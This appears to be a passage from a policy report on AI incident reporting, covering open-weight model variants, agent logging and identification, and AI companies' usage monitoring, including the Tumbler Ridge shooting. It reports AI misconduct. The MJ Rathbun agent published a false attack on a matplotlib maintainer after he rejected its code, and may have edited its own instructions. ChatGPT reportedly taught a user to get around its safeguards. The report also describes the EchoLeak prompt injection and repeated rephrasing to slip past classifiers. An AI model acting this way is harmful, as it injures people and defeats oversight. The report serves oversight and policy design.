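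These variants also show that a compute threshold has little to do with harm. The paper reports that someone can make one in about 15 minutes on a single graphics card. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is roughly 10¹⁷ operations, or a hundred-thousandth of what the appointment firm used. No plausible version of the one-third rule would cover so small a modification.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The total does not separate modified open-weight models from other tools. But the foundation has previously found offenders using models that they or others had fine-tuned for this purpose, and no commercial provider is in a position to notice this use.

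There is much less evidence of harm from modified language models. Sokhansanj's results come from tests, and criminals do not always need a modified copy. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots for criminals, both sold as WormGPT, and found that one ran on Grok, a commercial model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model. Harm from modified language models may be rare, or it may be hard to recognise, since a fraudulent email carries no sign of the model that wrote it.

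Some researchers expect the danger to grow. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider the Hugging Face breach less concerning than a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available local models could power an adaptive computer worm.

### Spreading the duty along the supply chain

In a memo responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang, who study technology and society, argue that reporting should cover everyone involved in putting a model to use, because developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents. They would also replace compute thresholds with criteria such as how independently a system acts, which tools it has and where it is used. A modified copy that schedules a clinic's appointments would then matter more for reporting than a much larger model that writes poems.

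Other industries already collect reports from several kinds of sources. Wei and Heim write that information about pesticide poisoning in the United States comes from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centers, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer. They also cite a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7%.

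With open-weight models, each organisation would have a different part of the story:

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Downloads from its own pages | Who uses the copies, and for what |
| Hosting site | Uploads, descriptions, download counts and complaints | What happens after a download |
| Cloud firm that rents out computers | Customers, payments and the size of computing jobs | What the models produce |
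| Firm that runs open-weight models for customers | Accounts, requests and outputs | The effect on other people |
| Deployer | The task, the complaints and often the harm | Whether other deployers have the same problem |

A law could require hosting sites to report serious cases and warn the original developer. This should take little extra effort, since the sites already remove some models after complaints. But a model removed from one site can reappear on another. Civitai, which hosted most of the deepfake variants, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hosts would need to share reports with one another to keep track of such copies.

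Cloud firms are a less promising source. SB 1047 would have required them to verify the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. CSIS notes that none of the newer state laws it compared places duties on cloud firms. To detect harmful output, a cloud firm would have to inspect its customers' work, including confidential medical and business data. It would be more reasonable to ask cloud firms to preserve account records after a serious incident and help investigators trace the customer. This would still miss people who run models on their own computers.

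Deployers are best placed to report actual harm, because they know what the system was doing and often hear from the person it hurt. There are far more deployers than frontier developers, so the total time reporting rules take up depends on whether deployers have to do anything before an incident. Suppose a country has 100,000 deployers, one in 1,000 has a serious incident each year, and a report takes ten hours. Together they would spend 1,000 hours a year on 100 reports. If every deployer also had to spend 20 hours a year on compliance documents, the total would rise by two million hours.

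Under these invented numbers, a duty that begins only when something serious happens looks better. But a deployer without records may not notice the incident or be able to explain it. Requiring deployers to keep basic logs for a few months would help, especially if the software supplier built in the logging. Logs of medical conversations create privacy risks, though, so a small clinic should not have to keep everything indefinitely.

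Small developers have more reason to worry about liability than about reporting paperwork. Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, objected to an earlier version of the RAISE Act because it placed responsibility on original developers, who can't easily predict what others will do with their models. He warned that this would discourage open-source development, and suggested that New York either regulate the whole supply chain or wait until the risks were clearer. His argument supports moving some duties to deployers, but not freeing original developers of all duties, since they know the model best and can warn everyone else who uses it.

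Researchers also need to be free to make and share modified copies. They may remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, or retrain it to test a defence. Open-weight models are useful to defenders too, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its servers. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, but not independent researchers or small non-profit groups. The exemption has little effect while the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, but it would matter a great deal if lawmakers lowered that threshold.

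A sensible compromise would be to require reports from deployers and hosting sites when they learn of serious harm, and to let everyone else report voluntarily. A researcher who published a modified copy would not have to track every download. Matias and Zhang also want shared reporting standards and infrastructure that makes reports easier to file, which would most help organisations without lawyers.

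New York and California could start with their existing channels for reports from the public, which a clinic or hosting site could also use. But officials don't have to review those reports, and the definition still covers only frontier models. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements, but the New York State Senate's text limits the whole law to frontier models. The office could ask OpenAI for more information after an incident, but it probably couldn't require a report from the firm that supplied the clinic's agent.

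## Agents built from a model, tools and other software

The clinic's appointment agent in the earlier example came from one firm, so an investigator would know where to start. But many agents have no single supplier. A hobbyist can download a free scaffold, rent models from several companies, add tools that strangers have published online, and run the result on a personal computer or a rented server. If the agent harms someone, each supplier can plausibly say that its part worked as intended.

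An agent that one company supplies and runs is easier to trace. Meta, for example, can presumably link what a Muse agent does to a customer's account. Muse had more than four million users within weeks of its launch in September 2026, according to Matias and Zhang.

### Where the records are

An agent works in a loop. The scaffold combines the user's request with standing instructions, notes from earlier work and recent results, then sends everything to a model. The model replies with text, which may include a command to use a tool such as a browser or an email account. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the next request and starts again. Each round can leave traces in several places controlled by different people.

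| Party | What it can log | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, replies and the paying account | Requests to other providers; what the agent's actions led to |
| Scaffold developer | Its own code and version history | Anything on users' machines, unless the software sends data back |
| Tool provider | Calls to tools on its own servers | Why the agent made the call; use of tools that run locally |
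| Operator (the person running the agent) | Almost everything the agent received and did | Effects on other people |
| Website where the agent acts | Posts, times, network addresses and account details | Whether an agent or a person is behind the account |
| Person harmed | The harm | Everything behind the account |

Only the operator could assemble a nearly complete record, and may have good reasons to delete it. Some facts may not be in any log. If an agent can rewrite its own standing instructions, the old versions are lost unless the scaffold saves them. A log may show that a user approved an action but not whether the user read it first. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds that a browser agent's logs may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

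Providers also delete their records after a time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept requests and replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

The law does not clearly assign responsibility for a hobbyist's agent either. Under the EU AI Act, someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the agent may have no deployer.

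### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to it. Willison noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent was responding to a task marked as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code.

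The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that attributed his decision to prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title, Shambaugh says the agent presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that people had installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh quotes the operator in his fourth post, and the AI Incident Database keeps a copy of that post. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

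The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog about its work and deal with replies itself. By their own account, the operator sent only messages of five to ten words and did not read the attack before it appeared. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but they seem from the context to have left out a "not".

The agent's standing instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down. The agent was allowed to edit the file containing these instructions, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote them.

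Shambaugh used public GitHub data to reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it instructions at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He was the target of the attack, but he also sets out the evidence against the explanation he favours.

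The agent's records might have settled the question, but the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Until about March 13, a model provider that kept requests for 30 days would still have had those made on the day of the attack. But the operator's published account did not name the providers, so outsiders did not know which ones to ask.

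### Which monitors would have recorded it

The table applies each monitor's rules to the attack. Only the first row describes a confirmed record.

| Monitor | Was the attack in scope? | Who could have reported it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as harm to a person's reputation | Anyone who submitted a public account |
| OECD's monitor | Yes, probably as a violation of rights | Nobody directly, because it relies on news articles |
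| AI companies' usage monitoring | Possibly, as harassment | Each provider, from its own share of the requests |
| California's SB 53 | No, because nobody died or was injured | A frontier developer or any member of the public, if the event had qualified |
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly not, because it harmed one person's reputation | The model's provider, if the event had qualified |

Some leading AI companies have also agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as covering only risks to national security and public safety, so it would leave out an attack on one volunteer.

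The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* draws on six reports, four of which are Shambaugh's own posts. He recognised the agent immediately, knew how such software worked and had time to write about it. Someone without those advantages might have taken it for an angry stranger and told nobody. Another report is a retraction notice from the news site Ars Technica, whose reporter had used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh never said. The database lists the false quotations as a separate incident.

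Neither the model nor the operator is publicly known. Shambaugh wrote that finding the computer running such an agent is impossible in practice, since OpenClaw requires no registration and Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account. This is probably right for a victim acting alone. A court might learn more, because GitHub, the server company and the model providers would normally have network addresses or payment details. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

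### What 177,000 agent tools show

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how quickly tools for agents are spreading. It covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for changing it.

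Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Filtering and a check by a language model reduced these to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The model also sorted the tools by whether they read information, help an agent reason, or act on something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank account. Human experts agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

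| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Share of downloads for tools that act | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of downloads for general-purpose tools | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers built with AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

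General-purpose tools let an agent work in what Stein calls unconstrained environments, for example by controlling a web browser. About 94% of their downloads were of tools that can act. Programmers still account for most use, since servers mainly for software development and other IT work made up 90% of downloads.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, and a download shows only that someone installed a server, which doesn't mean an agent used it. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If 1,000 people install a server with three tools that act and seven that read, the study counts 3,000 uses of tools that act and 7,000 uses of tools that read, even if everyone wanted the same tool. The study leaves out private tools and the ready-made connections in commercial chatbots.

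The term "unconstrained environment" describes what a tool can reach, and a person may still be supervising its every action. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervened, but the agent MJ Rathbun ran for more than two days with very little guidance. The study shows that more people are installing tools that could cause harm without supervision, but it doesn't measure how many leave them unsupervised.

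MJ Rathbun would also have been hard to find this way, because its operator told it to use GitHub's command-line program, which is not an MCP server and which people also use. Stein warns that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as they need them.

### How the AI Incident Database labels agents

Atherton and McGregor tell the database's editors to use the label "AI agent systems" if a system carried out consequential actions in several steps, through tools, permissions or authority that someone had delegated to it. Access to tools is not enough to qualify for the label. They ask editors to describe the authority that the system exercised, for example to delete files, send messages, change code or start a payment.

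This is a sensible test for a public database. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a label based on access would cover most of them and be of little use to researchers. Journalists are also more likely to report what a system did than what it was permitted to do.

But the rule leaves out authority that an agent had but did not use. Suppose two agents each delete a customer's files. One could only manage files, while the other could also empty the customer's bank account. Both incidents would get the same label, although the second customer was in much greater danger. The database has no separate field for permissions, the scaffold's settings or for whether a person approved the action. An editor can mention these in the description, but it is usually only about 500 characters long.

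The systems listed in the matplotlib record include the agent, the instruction file, OpenClaw, GitHub and matplotlib itself, and the record does not distinguish the software that acted from the software it acted on. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists the agent as a deployer, although the guide defines a deployer as a person or organisation. The operator has a separate label, "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun". The guide now discourages "Unknown" labels because they clutter the index, but without them it is harder to count the incidents in which nobody could identify the operator.

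### Keeping the evidence

Ezell and colleagues propose investigating incidents involving agents the way investigators study aviation accidents, by tracing a chain of causes. They look for "system factors" such as training and the scaffold, "contextual factors" such as the task and its tools, and "cognitive errors" such as misreading a request. In the matplotlib case, the system factor might be the combative instruction file, the contextual factor the closed proposal, and the cognitive error the false claims about Shambaugh's motives. Each may need a different remedy. For example, a scaffold could require approval before an agent edits its instructions, even if nobody could make the model more accurate.

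Under their proposal, an incident report would name the exact model and system version, the tools, what each tool allowed the agent to do and what access it required. Developers and deployers would keep more sensitive records for investigators:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for each part of the scaffold
- the model's written reasoning
- changes to the model or scaffold between versions
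- the agent's calls to each tool, the results and any errors
- how the agent gained access to an account or service

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not include the logs or reasoning that would explain why the assistant followed the instructions, so outsiders can't judge how well the fix addressed the cause.

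In August 2026, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting scheme. It would require participating companies to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The draft is meant for developers, deployers, cloud firms and tool providers, so it could combine records that no single company has. Its nine categories of evidence include prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, according to *what the evidence list actually defines*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish.

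SAFE would probably not have helped Shambaugh. It concerns cyber incidents, and an insulting blog post may not count as one. Also, an anonymous hobbyist who had not joined any such scheme held the most useful records. The same problem limits GovAI's recommendation that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve, since those developers would have had only fragments of this agent's history.

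Storage is a minor obstacle to keeping full logs. If an agent like MJ Rathbun sent a model 200 kilobytes of text every minute for 59 hours, the full log would be about 700 megabytes. Privacy is a much bigger obstacle because the text could include other people's emails, medical details and passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in reports and keeping complete ones for a limited time, with longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. They would also limit who qualifies for agreements under which a provider stores nothing. Fewer such agreements would make investigations easier, but a hospital or law firm may need one to protect its patients or clients.

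Even complete logs would not always show what happened. A model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer, and Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. MJ Rathbun gave a confused account of itself, saying both that its operator had guided it and that it had deployed itself. The most reliable evidence in the case was GitHub's record of when the agent acted, which neither the agent nor its operator controlled.

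### Identifying agents and their operators

One way to trace agents more reliably, as GovAI recommends, is to give each one an identifier, a code it would present to websites, much as a car carries a number plate. A registry or company could link the code to an operator and disclose the operator's name only after a serious incident. Shambaugh wants rules on agent identification and operator liability, and a duty on platforms to enforce both.

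A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected that people who misuse agents will not register them. Stein notes that agents using a browser are hard to tell from human users, so a website could not easily enforce the rule. People can also be mistaken for agents. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study which estimated that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. To reliably tell people from agents, websites might have to check everyone's identity, which would end anonymous posting for many people who have never used an agent.

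Identifiers could still help with careless operators, who may be more common than malicious ones. MJ Rathbun's operator never hid that MJ Rathbun was an agent, and might have accepted a scaffold that registered agents by default. A warning could then have reached the operator within hours.

An operator can also prove control of an agent without giving a name. When Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, he suggested that they send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the sender controlled the account. A website could use a similar method to pass on complaints while keeping the operator's identity private, though this would not help a victim who wanted to sue.

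### Autonomy and tool access as legal tests

Matias and Zhang propose criteria that include independence and tool access. These criteria would cover agents like MJ Rathbun, which was dangerous more because it could publish freely than because of the size of any one model.

Independence is hard to write into a legal test because it depends on settings. Stein points out that a user can let a coding agent skip its requests for permission by changing one option. Changing that option could bring the same software under a reporting law or take it outside, and only the user would know. A test based on tool access would be easier to check but would cover too much, because the same browser can be used to buy medicine or look up a train time. General-purpose tools already account for half of the downloads in Stein's study.

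A law could use both tests at different times. It could require developers of scaffolds with powerful tools to make them record permissions and approvals by default, with the logs staying on the user's machine. Reporting would be required only after an agent had used its authority and caused serious harm, which is close to the database's test for labelling agents. Hobbyists would then have no paperwork unless their agents caused such harm. Operators could still switch off the logging in free software or delete the files, so investigators would also need records from model providers and the websites where agents act.

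## What AI companies can see of how their models are used

A model provider may never have kept the records an investigator asks for, depending largely on how the customer accessed the model. OpenAI's staff can read a ChatGPT conversation that its software has flagged, but the company keeps no text for some business customers.

### From a log to a ban

Usage monitoring begins with a log. According to OpenAI's documentation for developers who build software on its models through its programming interface (API), abuse monitoring logs may contain their prompts, the model's replies and information derived from both, such as a classifier's output. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect someone from harm. The rules vary by function. For example, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for synthetic speech requests but not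 for transcription requests.

Anthropic deletes the text of a flagged conversation after two years at most but can keep the classification scores for up to seven. After deleting the text, it could still confirm that it had flagged the conversation but might no longer know what anyone wrote.

OpenAI described the next steps in an April 2026 policy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several automated tools:

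- classifiers
- reasoning models, which can assess longer passages
- hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files
- blocklists of forbidden items

Hash-matching is very reliable but finds only copies of files that someone has already identified. Threats of violence are usually new text, so finding them depends on classifiers and reasoning models. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying within a long conversation or across several.

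Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If they decide to ban the user, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans are not reported to the police, so the user is the only person outside the company who hears of them.

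OpenAI has added milder penalties. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user seemed fixated on seriously harming someone, and that it might pause an account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement did not define the warning signs or say how many accounts the company had banned. In November, OpenAI added a 24-hour pause for people who try to find child sexual abuse material.

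Human review is the slowest part of this process. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. If a flagged message waits weeks for review, the company can do little about an imminent threat.

### Coverage by channel

The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic say about the main ways of reaching their models.

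| Channel | What the company keeps | What its staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Conversations | Flagged conversations and their context |
| API on OpenAI's default terms | Prompts and replies for up to 30 days | Flagged content |
| API with zero data retention | No text by default; Anthropic keeps classifier results | Normally nothing, though OpenAI reviews images flagged as possible child abuse |
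| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Text in the customer's storage, or encrypted with the customer's keys | The category and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic's most capable models | Prompts and replies for 30 days | Flagged content, with a record of each access |
| Models bought through a cloud firm | Varies; the cloud firm may hold the data | Varies |
| Classified or military systems | Not covered by the retention rules for business customers | Not stated |

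Under zero data retention, classifiers still check each request from an approved business customer, but the AI company doesn't store the text afterwards. Anthropic still stores the text when it needs to do so to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring their users follow its rules.

Checking requests one at a time has an obvious weakness. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question and hope that one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance of success (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, 300 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

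1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A system without a memory treats the 300th attempt just like the first, whereas one with a memory could detect the pattern after a few dozen.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and future models of similar ability, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, including state-sponsored espionage, can be seen only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained text. If a classifier flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

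OpenAI decided to keep offering zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays under the customer's control. OpenAI's staff learn what type of activity the software detected and how serious it seems, but they cannot read the text unless the customer shares it.

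This protects confidential data well, but it removes human review, an important step in OpenAI's April policy. Under that policy, people review flags because automated systems may not fully capture a user's intent. OpenAI can't tell from an alert about serious violence whether the user is a novelist or someone planning an attack. It would have to ask the customer, who might not know or might be the person misusing the model. OpenAI would also have very little information to give the police.

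OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store flagged content and have people read it, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which could alert a customer who is misusing the model.

OpenAI may also see less of how companies abroad use its models, as a side effect of rules meant to keep data local. A business that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe, Canada, India or any other available region outside the United States must first get approval for one of the special retention arrangements, most of which limit what OpenAI's staff can read.

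Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies there, but the data stays with the cloud firm. Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring on the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Its classifiers rate the severity of harmful prompts and outputs, and the system looks for recurring patterns. A fraudster who used both ChatGPT and Azure would leave part of the evidence with each company, and each part might look minor on its own.

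Much less is known about classified use. Anthropic's rule for its most capable models lists the commercial clouds but not government networks. A military network with no internet connection can't send logs to the developer in the usual way, and anyone reviewing them would need a security clearance. Contracts that outsiders cannot read presumably determine what a company can see. The EU AI Act also excludes military systems from its reporting duties, so a fatal error by one of them could fall outside the regulator's scope, and the developer might not see it either.

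### A hundred threats among 100 million accounts

Real threats are so rare that they would be hard to find even with full access to every conversation. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning violence, and its classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 real threats along with about 100,000 other users.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
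- False alerts: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The share of alerts that are correct is:

99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

The classifier wrongly flags one harmless account in a thousand, but only one account in a million is dangerous. As a result, only about one alert in a thousand concerns a real threat, even though the classifier is right about nearly everyone. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For half of the alerts to be correct, the classifier would have to raise a thousand times fewer false alarms.

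At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take almost 17,000 hours. A company that received this many alerts every week would need more than 400 full-time reviewers for this one type of threat.

Reviewers also have to decide how sure they must be before calling the police. Suppose that with a low bar they refer 90% of the real threats they see and 1% of the false alerts, and that with a high bar they refer 50% of the real threats and 0.01% of the false alerts.

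| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred | 89 | About 50 |
| Harmless people referred | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 8% | 83% |
| Real threats not referred | 11 | About 50 |

With the low bar, police would visit a thousand people who had written a violent story, made a joke or vented about an ex-husband. Some of those visits could end badly, and officers who found nothing eleven times out of twelve might stop taking the referrals seriously. The high bar avoids most of this, but an additional 39 or so dangerous people go unreported. A company that hears mainly from wrongly reported users will tend to prefer the high bar, though that may change if someone it did not report kills a person.

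Real classifiers do better when the file itself contains the harmful material. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse. One early user, the company fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Another early user, invideo AI, banned someone in one of every four flagged cases. OpenAI estimated that the tool flags 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, which makes each flag nearly twice as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

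These figures leave out the abusive images that the tool missed, and fal's 72% covers only the tool's highest-confidence flags. An abusive image is illegal whatever the user meant by it, whereas a threat depends on what the writer intends to do later, which no classifier can observe.

The law also treats the two problems differently. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, the company made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement, which it presented as part of its work against violence. That is about one referral for every 300 child abuse reports in an average quarter of the first half. Some of the difference must come from how often each kind of content appears, but a company has much less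 reason to set a high threshold for reporting when it is required to report.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI confirmed the ban was for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

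In a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025 (O’Leary, 2026). Reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

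Several employees disagreed and urged senior leaders to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Peak summarises. The messages described scenarios involving gun violence, and some staff took them as a sign that the user intended to act.

Monitoring worked as designed up to this point. The software flagged the conversations, and reviewers judged them serious enough for a ban. But the case didn't meet the company's definition of a reportable threat, so the company didn't call the police, who therefore had no chance to decide whether to act. Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented a shooting the following February.

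O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a person may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would refer the account to the police.

That judgment is easier to make now that the account's owner has killed people. OpenAI has not published how many other accounts looked similar in June 2025 but belonged to people who harmed no one. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the old threshold was unreasonable or the company was unlucky.

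O'Leary dated the change to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria before the attack. Global News asked for the exact date but had received no answer when it published its report. If the change came before the attack, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence under the old rules, but the letter does not mention any such check.

The ban also failed to keep the shooter out. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then reported the account to the police. A ban can leave a company knowing less about a dangerous person, who may return under another name or move to a competitor.

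Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on February 24. They wanted new ways for the company to alert police to dangerous conversations, and said the government would consider changing the law if these did not come quickly, as Osman (2026) reported for the news site The Logic. In its letter two days later, OpenAI promised:

- direct points of contact with Canadian police, which the ministers had requested
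- further work on its referral criteria with the government and Canadian experts
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts
- regular checks of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence
- referrals to local support for users in distress

Solomon later said that he had asked for several actions and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to them, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*.

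On September 21, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that every claim is untested and that no court has held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police. Psychotherapists in California do have a duty to protect identifiable people whom their patients threaten. But a therapist knows each of a few dozen patients, whereas OpenAI knows most of its hundreds of millions of users only from what they type.

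The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Later that week, an American journalist who had obtained some of the chats revealed more about them. They showed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. OpenAI's February letter had described the user's violation but not ChatGPT's responses.

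The case became public because of the shooting, and the AI Incident Database now keeps a copy of the letter. If the user had never acted, the flag, the staff's disagreement and the ban would probably all have stayed inside OpenAI.

### More referrals, few details

OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and it credited them with disrupting violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. It is therefore unclear how far OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referrals since Tumbler Ridge.

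OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, which puts his arrest around June 20. OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, so it can't be one of the 200.

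The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, a court would struggle to tell whether he raised the idea of violence himself or was responding to something the chatbot wrote. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, even when the chatbot's replies embarrass the company.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the number of bans or referrals. The most useful figures would be the number of alerts, the share that reviewers dismissed, the number of referrals and what the police found. Those figures could replace the invented ones in the base-rate example.

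### What threat reports leave out

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI's February 2026 report covered accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and people posing as law firms and American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). These reports can contain details that journalists could not have found. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports about other covert operations, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts. Those editing requests helped OpenAI learn about a large operation.

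Each company chooses which cases to publish. Readers don't know how many investigations it closed without a report, how many suspects it never identified, or how many accounts it banned for similar behavior. A series of reports about Russia and China could mean that those countries misuse AI the most, that investigators look hardest there, or that these cases are the least awkward to announce. A company has less reason to publicize a case in which its model helped a paying customer do serious harm.

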